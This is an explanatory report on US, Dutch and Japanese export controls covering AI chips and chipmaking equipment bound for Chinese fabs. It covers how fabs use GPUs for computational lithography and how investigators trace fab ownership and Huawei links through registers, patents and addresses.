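# Tracing AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs: buyers, intermediaries and suppliers

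## Fabs, AI chips and the export rules

Chinese chip factories, or fabs, rely largely on foreign equipment. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put Chinese spending with the world's five largest equipment makers at $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. Chinese equipment makers held 14% of the domestic market in 2023. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan forbid some of these foreign sales and require licences for others. The United States also controls exports of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Fabs can use these chips in their own production. Tracing means finding out which fab bought what, from whom and by what route. Enforcement officials use it to bring cases, and legislators, journalists and researchers use it to learn whether the rules work and what the fabs are building.

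### Who does what in chipmaking

Few of the companies whose names appear on chips own a fab. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design chips and pay others to make them, though Huawei also has close ties to several Chinese fabs. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, run fabs for these customers. Intel and the big memory companies both design and make chips.

All fabs buy machines from toolmakers. The Select Committee estimates that five companies hold 80–85% of that market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Fabs rely on the toolmakers for service and spare parts long after buying a machine, and those purchases also leave records.

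A fab builds a chip in layers on a silicon wafer, repeating a short cycle of steps many times:

- Deposition machines lay down a thin film of material.
- In lithography, a machine known as a scanner shines light through a master pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist.
- Etching machines cut the film away wherever the developed photoresist leaves it bare.
- Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.
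- Inspection and measuring machines look for defects and check that each layer sits squarely on the one below.

ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. KLA specialises in inspection and measurement, Lam and Tokyo Electron specialise in etching, deposition and cleaning, and Applied Materials sells almost everything except lithography. So a fab buys from several suppliers in at least three countries, and no single supplier's records cover all of its equipment.

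### Nodes and multipatterning

The industry calls each generation of chipmaking a node and labels it with a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), using smaller lengths for newer generations. The label is only a rough guide to sophistication, and a "7 nm" chip need not have any part that measures 7 nm.

The size of the smallest feature a scanner can print depends mostly on the wavelength of its light. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion scanners, use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. An immersion scanner can print features as small as 38 nm in one exposure, according to Graphien, a pseudonymous chip engineer who explained the subject in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2023.

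Fabs can get below that limit by printing a layer in several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Suppose a fab wants lines 19 nm wide with 19 nm gaps between them. An immersion scanner cannot print that pattern in one exposure, but it can print every second line, and the fab can slim those lines by etching. The scanner then shifts the pattern by 38 nm and prints the missing lines in the gaps. If the second exposure lands 5 nm off, each new line has a gap of 14 nm on one side and 24 nm on the other, and the chip may fail. Engineers call this positioning error overlay. At the 7 nm node, Graphien writes, a handful of critical layers needed three or four passes. A fab can improve its overlay by keeping each wafer on a single scanner, measuring more often, or stripping and reprinting bad layers, but each of these slows production or requires more machines. EUV needs fewer passes, but the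 Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. A Chinese fab that wants to make advanced chips therefore has to buy more DUV scanners and measuring tools than a foreign rival would.

Export rules also set numerical limits for scanners, and a poorly chosen definition has let a scanner escape control before. The standard formula for the finest printable feature is k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture of the lens, where k1 is a scaling factor for the process. For an immersion scanner, a realistic k1 is 0.27, which gives 38 nm. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department set its limit at 45 nm but fixed k1 at 0.35. Graphien points out that the same scanner came out at 50 nm under that definition and escaped the control. A year later the department changed k1 to 0.25 and added limits on overlay. Whether a shipment needed a licence depends on the exact scanner model and the shipment date,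 so "a DUV scanner" is too vague a finding for a tracer.

### What counts as an advanced-node chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. Many of its controls depend on whether a fab makes "advanced-node" chips, which BIS defines separately for logic chips, which compute, and for the two main kinds of memory. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) sets out the legal wording. A logic chip is advanced if its node is 16/14 nm or less, or if its transistors are nonplanar, meaning they stand up from the wafer instead of lying flat. NAND flash memory, which stores data without power, is advanced at 128 layers or more.

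BIS has changed its threshold for advanced DRAM, a computer's working memory. In December 2024 it set the threshold at a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. It soon tightened both tests, raising the cell limit to 0.0026 square micrometres, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). On the usual cell layout, that raises the threshold from roughly 18 nm to roughly 21 nm, so a DRAM fab could become "advanced" without changing its products.

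### Controls on machines, buyers and uses

Some export controls depend on the machine, and others depend on the buyer or the intended use. EUV scanners and the newer immersion DUV scanners are restricted for all buyers in China. Older immersion scanners are barred only to certain Chinese companies, and a scanner in a Chinese fab is usually a lawful purchase. The Select Committee found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, but stated expressly that it was not alleging any breach of the law.

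The main tool against particular buyers is the Entity List, on which BIS names parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Listed companies can still receive these goods if BIS grants one. BIS listed SMIC in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy and then granted licences for equipment. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies from China's chip supply chain, by the count in Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, and gave sixteen entities at the centre of Huawei's and SMIC's effort a stricter designation, Footnote 5.

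Listings are tied to legal names, which gives a restricted company a reason to build its next fab under a new name. BIS wrote a rule to extend listings to affiliates of certain listed companies, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year, to 9 November 2026. Whether the rule applies to a shipment to an unlisted affiliate therefore depends partly on the shipment's date.

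BIS can also tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export to a particular customer now needs a licence. Outsiders may never see these letters, so a sale that appears to need no licence under the public lists may in fact have needed one.

US export rules apply to goods outside the US in several ways. Sending an item covered by these rules from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which needs the same permission as an export. This was the central issue in the Applied Materials case, which concerned machines that reached SMIC through South Korea. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is covered if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25% for goods going to China. BIS has cut that share to zero for some advanced lithography machines. The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering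 foreign goods made with US technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them, even if the goods contain no American parts. Almost any modern machine contains chips, and almost all chips are made on production lines with US tools, so the Select Committee argues that BIS could lawfully apply this rule to any foreign chipmaking machine.

The December 2024 BIS rules exempt countries with equivalent controls of their own, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. Rhodium Group's analysts read the exemption as pressure on those countries to align with US controls or lose it. The Dutch and Japanese lists of controlled tools largely match the American one, but the two governments have been much less strict about particular buyers and about servicing machines already in China. The Select Committee concluded from the toolmakers' sales data that non-US companies could sell billions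 of dollars of equipment a year to restricted Chinese firms that their American rivals could not supply. Similar tools in the same fab, such as a Tokyo Electron etcher and a Lam etcher, may therefore have been sold and serviced under quite different rules.

### When an AI chip goes into a fab

An AI chip can need an export licence because of its own performance or because of where it will be used. Section 744.23(a)(2)(i) of the US export regulations requires a licence for "any items" subject to US rules if the exporter knows that they will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility in China where advanced-node production takes place.

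"Any items" includes AI chips, with no minimum performance. An exporter would therefore need a licence even for a graphics card that could otherwise go to China freely, if it knew the card would help to run an advanced production line. But the paragraph covers only items used for development or production. It probably doesn't cover a card in the same fab's payroll office, or one used only for assembly, testing or packaging, which BIS excludes as long as the work does not alter the chip's technology level.

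The rule is narrower when the exporter does not know which node the fab runs. BIS then requires a licence only for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Chips belong to a different product group, so under this rule an exporter unsure of the node needs a licence for an etcher but not for an ordinary graphics card. Proof of what a fab produces, and of what the seller knew, is therefore more important for chips than for machines. This paragraph does not cover fabs with the Footnote 5 tag, because the Entity List already governs sales to them.

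BIS presumes it will deny a licence when the applicant's customer is Chinese, and approve one when the customer is a company from the United States or certain allied countries that has no Chinese majority owner. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) amended the section in January to allow case-by-case review of some AI chips. The licence requirement for a Chinese advanced-node fab is clear, but it is doubtful how much this change improves the chance of getting a licence. The applicant must also certify that no end-use control prohibits the sale, and section 744.23 is itself an end-use control.

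### AI chips in December 2026

Under the January rule, BIS now reviews exports to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP near 15,800. It falls below both limits, as do the weaker H20 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred, as The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes.

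The conditions cap shipments to China at half of what the maker ships to US customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its remote users, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial if a dealer in another country sends an H200 to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so a lawful H200 has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and one that came straight from a warehouse in Southeast Asia is suspect.

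In November, Eastland and Ford reported in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data released by a House committee. The buyers they name are internet companies and the carmaker BYD, not foundries. An approved licence is poor evidence of a delivery, because far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Beijing has held back imports to favour domestic suppliers. Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped all licensed shipments and gave no reason.

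For some years, Chinese companies also appeared free to rent advanced chips that they could not lawfully buy, using data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this trade. BIS closed most of the loophole with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) stresses that the control applies even when a data centre changes its customers long after the chips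 arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates in the list. The rule also makes it harder for foundries outside China to accept a little-known designer's word that an advanced chip falls below the AI limits.

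BIS maintains that an October 2023 rule already made chip rentals to Chinese companies unlawful. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the agency's claims about past deals are open to dispute. Anyone who finds that a Chinese firm rented chips abroad in 2025 should report the rental without saying whether it was legal.

### Why buyers left records, and what a trace must establish

These rules mainly affect sellers and shippers. Washington claims authority over transfers inside China but has little means of enforcing it there, and Chinese law generally did not make it a crime to buy American chips restricted by US rules. Buyers so had little reason to hide. Chinese institutions advertised for Nvidia chips by model name and published the winning bidder and the price. Most of the known records of this kind concern universities, military units and data centres, not fabs. Beijing's limits on H200 imports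 may make buyers more discreet.

If an Nvidia server is found in the machine room of a Chinese fab, a tracer has to establish five facts to determine what its presence means.

1. **The item.** An H20, an H200 and a Blackwell chip have different legal positions, and so do two scanners a model apart.
2. **The buyer.** This is the legal entity on the contract, checked against the lists as they stood on the day of the sale, together with whoever stands behind it.
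3. **The seller.** An American manufacturer, a Dutch one and a Shenzhen reseller answer to different rules, and under section 744.23 liability depends on what the seller knew.
4. **The route.** The same H200 may be lawful if it came from the United States under licence and unlawful if a dealer in a third country sent it on.
5. **The use.** The server may help to develop 7 nm chips, inspect wafers on a 40 nm line or run the payroll. This is usually the hardest fact to get from documents, because a purchase record seldom has to state what the buyer will do with the goods.

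## What fabs use AI chips for

The biggest computing job in chipmaking is computational lithography. This means working out what shapes to put on a mask (the master pattern in a scanner) so that the right pattern comes out on the wafer. TSMC and Samsung run this work on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the same chips that AI companies buy. TSMC also uses them to sort defects, simulate materials and schedule production. There is much less evidence about Chinese fabs. A Chinese software supplier wrote in 2022 that production lines were using its GPU-based mask software, but there is no known public record of a leading Chinese fab buying or renting an Nvidia chip that US rules restrict.

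### How software corrects a mask

Light spreads as it passes the edges of the mask's pattern, and the scanner's lens catches only part of it, so the image on the wafer is blurred. This matters once features are about as small as the wavelength. Lines come out too short, square corners come out round, and a line in a dense group prints at a different width from the same line standing alone. *Computational Lithography Technology Under Chip Manufacture Context* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers distort the mask in the opposite direction to cancel these errors, a technique called optical proximity correction (OPC). The 38 nm limit of an immersion scanner already includes the benefit of such corrections.

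At first engineers took the corrections from a table of line widths and spacings. Modern software simulates the print instead. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, used a standard version of the loop:

1. The software cuts the outline of every shape on the mask into short segments.
2. It simulates the pattern that this mask would print.
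3. At each segment it measures the edge placement error, the distance between the printed edge and the intended one.
4. It proposes a move for each segment. If an edge prints 4 nm short, and shifting the mask edge by 1 nm shifts the printed edge by 2 nm, it proposes a move of 2 nm.
5. It accepts only moves that leave the shapes wide enough and far enough apart for a mask maker to produce.
6. It goes back to step 2 with the new mask.

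The loop has to repeat because moving an edge also changes the light falling on its neighbours. The conventional runs that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used to train an AI model went through the loop 16 times.

The simulation in step 2 is usually the slowest part. Its core is a weighted sum of convolutions:

I(r) = Σₖ λₖ |(M ⊗ Φₖ)(r)|²

Here I(r) is the brightness at a point r on the wafer and M is the mask. Each Φₖ is a small blur pattern representing part of how the scanner's light source and lens smear the image, and λₖ is its weight. The symbol ⊗ denotes convolution, in which the software centres the blur pattern on r, multiplies it point by point with the mask beneath and adds up the products. It then squares the magnitude of each result, applies the weight and sums over all the blur patterns. In the simplest model of the photoresist, the printed edge falls where the brightness crosses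 a fixed threshold. Using more blur patterns makes the simulated image more accurate but takes longer to compute.

This arithmetic suits GPUs well because every point needs the same multiplications and additions, and no point has to wait for the result at the next. A GPU can therefore work on thousands of points at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) has far fewer units, though each is better at complicated sequences of steps. Shi and colleagues mention a 1990s workstation that took about 16 minutes to correct a patch of 48 by 27 micrometres. At that rate, one mask for the largest area a scanner can expose, 26 by 33 mm, would have taken about 20 years.

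Inverse lithography software divides the whole mask into pixels and can adjust each one, rather than only moving the edges of the designer's shapes. It simulates the print, often at several settings of focus and exposure dose, and adds up the squared differences from the target. It then calculates how changing each pixel would affect that total and adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it. The resulting mask has curved shapes, along with extra marks that are too fine to print but sharpen the features around them.

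According to *Inverse Lithography Technology (ILT) Under Chip Manufacture Context* (Meng, Chen and Ni, 2026), running ILT on a full chip often takes more than 100 hours. In 2019 the American firm D2S cut this to about 48 hours with a machine built from dozens of GPU–CPU pairs. Among makers of logic chips, only Intel and TSMC have applied ILT to full chips. TSMC used GPUs, but Intel used large numbers of CPUs, so even the most demanding form of this work does not strictly require a GPU.

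### How much time GPUs save

If simulation takes half the run time, moving only the simulation to a GPU can cut the total by at most half. Most of the remaining time goes to geometry, such as merging overlapping polygons, finding each edge's neighbours and checking the mask rules. These tasks suit GPUs badly because the data are scattered in memory and different shapes need different steps, but Nvidia's cuLitho library moves nearly all of them onto the GPU.

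Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and the Belgian research institute IMEC, tested cuLitho on 25 chip layouts. On Nvidia H200s it ran 34 times faster than the CPU version. Adding a neural network that generated a good starting mask halved the number of rounds of correction and raised the speedup to 57 times. The team then used some of the saved time to correct each mask at three focus settings instead of one, which cut the speedup to 14 times, or 24 times with the neural network. On real wafers, these masks worked over a focus range 35% wider than the CPU-corrected ones. All the layouts were for EUV printing in a single exposure, so the figures are only a rough guide for a Chinese fab using DUV.

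In production the benefit looks smaller. NVIDIA (2026) reported that cuLitho gives TSMC a 20–50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time, at the same cost of ownership. The price of the hardware explains part of the gap. Even in the IMEC tests, a 57-fold gain in speed cut the computing cost per layer by a factor of only 5.7. TSMC's existing CPU system may also be better tuned than the test baseline. The production figure is probably the better guide for a fab deciding what to buy, and it suggests that a foundry without GPUs pays more or waits longer but can still make its masks. Samsung also runs OPC with cuLitho, according to NVIDIA's *Accelerate Computational Lithography for Optical Proximity Correction*, which gives no figures.

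Some speed-ups hardly depend on the chip. In *Physics-Informed Neural Systems for the Simulation of EUV Electromagnetic Wave Diffraction* (2026), a neural network simulated light scattering from a three-dimensional EUV mask over 200 times faster than a rigorous solver, after less than 20 seconds of training. The gain came from replacing the solver, so a fab short of GPUs could also benefit.

### More masks without EUV

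Multipatterning adds to the computing because each exposure of a layer normally needs its own mask, so software first has to split the layer between masks. Shi and colleagues describe the usual method as a colouring problem, in which the program marks every pair of shapes too close to print together, then assigns the two shapes to different masks. Some layouts can't be split between two masks. If three shapes are all too close to each other, for example, the fab needs a third mask or a changed design. Shi and colleagues write that layers may need splitting three or four ways at 10–7 nm without EUV.

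The software then corrects each mask separately, but four masks probably take less than four times as much computing as one. Simulation time grows mainly with the total mask area, which quadruples, while the time spent processing geometry depends more on the number of shapes, which barely changes with splitting.

Better correction can also eliminate an exposure. Meng and colleagues cite a 2017 evaluation by Synopsys, an American design-software company, and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, in which inverse lithography made it possible to print a DRAM contact layer with one mask instead of two. A fab without EUV has a strong incentive to use this technique, since computing is much easier to add than scanners.

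### Inspection, yield and simulation

Fabs photograph wafers during production to find broken lines, stray particles and other faults. At the newest nodes, the circuits are so dense that older image-processing methods struggle. *PWDD-Net*, a 2026 paper, addresses this problem with a neural network for finding defects. TSMC uses Nvidia's vision software to classify defects at nanometre scale. Nvidia reports better detection and less relabelling of training images but gives no figures.

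Other models predict yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and help explain it. *Detecting Important Features and Predicting Yield from Defects Detected by SEM* surveys two main approaches. Some models use maps of failed chips, because a ring of failures has a different cause from a scratch. Others use measurements taken during production. TSMC runs the second type of analysis on GPUs, with hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps. NVIDIA describes the resulting drop in process variation only as "significant".

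TSMC's chemistry simulations for new chip materials run 50 times faster on average with Nvidia's software. TSMC also uses H200s to schedule which wafers go to which machine and when. An H200 found in a Chinese fab is therefore not necessarily being used to correct masks.

### How many chips the work needs

A tracer who knows only the size of a purchase needs to know how many chips a fab would use. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate that a foundry correcting 30 full-size layers a day would need 353 H200 systems instead of 40,690 CPU servers. Such systems normally hold eight GPUs each, so the foundry would need 2,824 H200s, or about 94 for each layer corrected per day. AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond* gives a count of 89 masks for Nvidia's H100, an advanced chip. If each mask took as long as a layer in the estimate, the full set would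 take about 8,400 GPU-days, which is 8,400 GPUs for one day or 84 for 100 days.

This figure is probably too high, because many of a chip's layers are coarse and easy to correct. NVIDIA said in 2024 that a typical mask set takes 30 million or more CPU hours. If a CPU hour means one hour on a single core, and each server in the estimate has 128 cores, the same conversion gives only about 700 GPU-days. Inverse lithography could multiply either figure by ten.

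Training a large AI model takes far more computation. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations. One H200 working at 40% of its peak speed would take about 260,000 days to do this. The largest models of 2026 need considerably more computation.

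| H200s bought | One full-size layer | One chip's mask set | The AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 12 days | 3 months to 3 years | 90 years |
| 100 | about a day | 1 week to 3 months | 7 years |
| 2,824 | 48 minutes | 6 hours to 3 days | 3 months |

An order for one or two servers is therefore almost no evidence about large-model training, whoever places it. The same order could matter at a fab. Shi and colleagues describe chipmakers running OPC on clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of CPU cores. At 128 cores per server, one H200 does the work of roughly 1,800 cores, so four eight-GPU servers could match a cluster of 50,000 cores. This holds only if the fab's software runs almost entirely on GPUs, as cuLitho does. If the software uses GPUs only to speed up the simulation, the same servers might do little more than halve the run time.

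The number of AI chips a fab has is also a poor guide to how it uses them. A hundred H200s could be used to correct masks or to run a chatbot for the fab's engineers.

### What is known about Chinese fabs

The best direct evidence is the 2022 review by Shi and colleagues. Its lead author worked at Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company that makes lithography software and measuring equipment, and one co-author worked at SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. They write that in 2017 Dongfang Jingyuan achieved full-chip inverse lithography on a mixed CPU and GPU platform, and that the technology was by then in use on production lines. They also report that a production line had validated the company's deep-learning tool for building lithography models.

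They do not name the fab, the maker of the GPUs or the number installed. SMIC is a reasonable guess because of the co-author, but a joint paper does not prove that SMIC was the customer. The claim also does not point to a breach of export rules, since the work began five years before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China.

Meng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and a Shanghai lithography-software firm, write, however, that the use of inverse lithography in mainland China "remains limited". They give two reasons: most Chinese production is at older nodes where ordinary OPC is good enough, and fabs lack supporting equipment such as machines that write curved masks quickly. But the lack of EUV has pushed Chinese researchers to study the method for DUV in more depth. The two accounts are compatible if only a few production lines use inverse lithography.

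No known tender, contract or company filing shows SMIC, the Hua Hong foundry group, or the memory makers YMTC and CXMT buying or renting a restricted chip from Nvidia. This is weak evidence that they have none, because a company can buy servers privately or through a contractor, and the chips may belong to a mask shop or software supplier instead. A thorough search of the fabs' tenders could still reveal a purchase or rental.

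Suppliers' stock-market filings are another source. Dongfang Jingyuan has applied to list in Shanghai and raise 2.5 billion yuan (Securities Times, *东方晶源科创板IPO获受理 拟募资25亿元*). By mid-July the exchange had begun questioning the company (Zhitong Finance, *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired*, 2026). Chinese prospectuses usually name a company's largest suppliers, and the exchange's questions can reveal more about its equipment and customers.

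Fabs could plausibly rent AI chips too, but this is undocumented. Shi and colleagues note that a fab's own cluster costs a lot to maintain and is partly idle outside peak periods, and that many software makers were trying out cloud computing. However, a foundry would hesitate to send the data for a mask set to a rented data centre abroad, because they contain the customer's whole chip design.

Chinese fabs could plausibly use AI chips in the other ways TSMC does, for the same technical reasons. SMIC makes 7 nm chips with immersion scanners and gets weak yields, so it has strong reason to want better masks and defect analysis, but this does not show that it has bought AI chips for either purpose. The licence rule for advanced-node fabs can cover ordinary graphics cards, so anyone tracing chips to these fabs should look for those cards as well as H200s.

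### Chinese-made chips as substitutes

A fab could also use Chinese AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, though how well they would work depends on the task. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, reports that China's technology giants are turning from general-purpose GPUs to custom chips. Custom AI chips mainly speed up neural networks, so they should be able to handle defect inspection or propose a starting mask. The geometric calculations in mask correction would be harder to move to these chips. Some need high-precision arithmetic, which designers of AI chips often sacrifice for speed, and many need irregular access to memory. Software written for Nvidia's chips would also need rewriting. Whether any Chinese fab has made the switch is unknown.

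*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited 7 nm production is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than Chinese design skill. Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaker, may become a second source of 7 nm chips. In March, the Hindustan Times article *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip* reported that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process in Shanghai.

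The shortage should affect fabs less than AI companies, because a fab can do useful work with dozens or hundreds of chips and SMIC makes some of these chips itself. A fab that switched to domestic chips would be harder to trace, because the chips would not cross a border and so would not appear in customs data or export licences.

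## Working out who stands behind a fab

In the autumn of 2024, American toolmakers needed a licence to sell to PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker on the Entity List, but they could sell most of the same machines without one to two other Shenzhen chipmakers, PST and SwaySure. The same state-owned company owned all three. Officials and researchers in Washington also believed that all three worked for Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. Company records are good evidence of the common owner, but the evidence that Huawei controls the fabs comes mostly from unnamed sources, and Huawei denies it.

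It is usually hard to work out who stands behind a linked fab, because it reportedly works for a restricted company that does not formally own it. An investigator who checks only the shareholders will miss the connection, but may overstate it by relying on press reports.

### Finding the company in the register

English names are a poor starting point because a Chinese company's legal name is in Chinese and translators render it differently. PST also appears as Pengxinxu, PXX, Pengxingxu and Pensun, and SwaySure as Shengweixu. Translation software translates PXW's Chinese short name as "Pengxin Micro" because its last character means "micro". The summary in BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) uses "Si'En Qingdao" for the chipmaker that usually writes its name SiEn, and "Changguang Jizhi Optical Technology" for a company that trades in English as ZETOP. Entity List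 entries often include aliases, but a search for one English spelling can still miss a company that BIS has listed.

An investigator who has a company's Chinese name can search the official register, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. It gives each company an 18-character code, which normally stays the same when the company changes its name. The entry also contains the address, founding date, shareholders, directors and a dated list of changes. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha copy these records and use them to draw ownership trees, though users outside China cannot always get access.

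The investigator then looks up each shareholder that is itself a company, and that company's shareholders, until the chain ends at a person or a government body. For the Shenzhen companies the chain is short. The House Select Committee on the CCP traced it in its 2025 report on the toolmakers:

- **Shenzhen SASAC**, the commission that holds the city government's shares in companies
  - **Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group**, its subsidiary
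    - **PXW** and **PST**, which make logic chips
    - **SwaySure**, which makes DRAM
    - **SiCarrier**, which makes chipmaking equipment

SiEn is in Qingdao, about 1,600 km away, and does not appear in this chain.

The committee cites Chinese company disclosures for these links in its endnotes. The disclosure for PXW dates from July 2022, more than three years before the report. It is good evidence of who owned PXW when BIS listed it that December, but anyone checking a sale made in 2025 would need a newer record. The register also shows only the shareholder of record, so it would not show a private agreement to hold the shares for someone else.

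A common owner is also weaker evidence of a link between companies when the owner is a city government, which can own many companies that have little to do with one another. Shenzhen SASAC also has a large stake in the phone maker Honor, possibly just under 50%, which it bought from Huawei in 2020. Huawei does invest openly in the industry, and the Select Committee counts Huawei stakes in more than 60 Chinese semiconductor companies since 2019, some of them majority holdings. But no public evidence shows that Huawei owns shares in the four Shenzhen companies, so any case that they work for Huawei has to rest on other evidence.

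### People, patents and addresses

Every Chinese company must name a legal representative, a person with the power to sign for it and bind it. At SiCarrier this is Yu Hai. The Select Committee found the same name in the disclosures of four other companies, as legal representative, manager or director:

- Zhuhai Cornerstone, which makes chemicals such as photoresists
- Shenzhen Xinkailai Industrial Machinery, which appears to make several kinds of tool, particularly for etching
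- Shanghai Yuliangsheng, which works on lithography and has reportedly built a prototype DUV scanner
- ZETOP, which makes advanced optics

The committee describes all four as SiCarrier subsidiaries. A shared officer does not by itself prove that they are, and two people can have the same name. But the same name is unlikely to appear five times in such a small industry by coincidence, and together the companies cover much of what a fab has to buy. BIS also grouped them, listing all five in a single paragraph in December 2024.

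Career histories are harder to interpret. Congressional investigators have written that former Huawei executives run SwaySure. They also cite an article about the company whose headline mentions a former TSMC plant manager and a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida. New chipmakers need experienced staff, and Huawei is one of China's largest technology employers. Former staff are much stronger evidence of a link when they arrive as a team or keep a post at the old company.

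Patent applications name their applicants and inventors, so a joint application shows that two organisations worked together. Applications also show what a company is developing. The committee used an application from Xinkailai, filed ten days after BIS listed the company, to establish that it works on etching equipment. China normally publishes applications after 18 months unless the applicant asks for earlier publication, so a lack of recent joint patents is very weak evidence that two organisations aren't working together.

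An address connects the paper company to a place, but a registered address may only be an office, and two firms at the same address may simply rent space in the same industrial park. It is more useful to find out whether a fab is being built at the site, and who is building it. Publicly listed contractors can help, because they publish accounts that the fab does not control. In describing PXW, the committee cites the 2022 annual report of Yaxiang System Integration, a cleanroom contractor listed in Shanghai.

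### How the case about Huawei built up

In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs. Reports that year put the number of plants at five, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers, so they had a motive to raise the alarm. They also buy from the same toolmakers as the Chinese fabs, so they were probably well placed to hear about large orders. In October Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese companies were helping to build the plants.

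A year later the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for action against PST, SwaySure and SiEn. They argued mainly that SwaySure and PST carried the same risk as PXW, which BIS had listed in 2022 because it might divert goods to a company already on the list. The state group that controlled PXW also controlled SwaySure and was believed to control PST. Shared ownership is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the argument needs a second link to Huawei, since the shared owner is the city.

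The letter's evidence for that second link was thin. The letter claimed that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure and that the two companies did research together, and its footnotes for those claims cite two posts on forum and question-and-answer sites run by Baidu, the Chinese search company. One is about a DRAM patent application by "HW" and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its title does not mention SwaySure. Posts like these are useful leads, but an investigator still has to find the patent or the executive's CV.

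BIS listed PST, SwaySure, SiEn and SiCarrier on 2 December 2024, finding that they posed "a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to make advanced-node chips in China. It made no finding in that passage about who owned them and did not publish the facts behind its decision. The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", and a majority of the agencies on the reviewing committee can add a company. So a listing is good evidence that several agencies saw information they found persuasive, but well short of proof in court.

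BIS gave PST, SwaySure and SiEn the stricter Footnote 5 designation, which extends the controls to more foreign-made goods, but did not give it to SiCarrier. For PST and SwaySure, BIS reviews applications for some less sensitive items case by case. For SiEn, it presumes denial for all items, although the public evidence about SiEn is the weakest of the three. The Select Committee says Huawei had at least serious discussions about investing in SiEn, citing a 2021 Nikkei Asia article. BIS may know more about SiEn than the public does, or it may have been more worried about what SiEn makes.

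Other writers describe the relationship much more strongly than BIS did. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) states that Huawei controls the unlisted firms in its network, based on a corporate family tree that its authors call incomplete. Rhodium Group wrote that all sixteen Footnote 5 entities were working closely with Huawei, but BIS gave a different reason for listing one of them, the memory maker Wuhan Xinxin, and did not mention Huawei. Relying only on the strongest descriptions will overstate the evidence for Huawei's ties to these firms.

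In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of Guanlan, on the outskirts of Shenzhen. According to heise online's summary, the Planet Labs images, taken in 2022 and April 2025, show that three large plants went up between those dates. The Financial Times reported that Huawei ran one of them, to make 7 nm smartphone and AI chips, and that SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the other two, one each. PXW and PST were to operate other fabs nearby.

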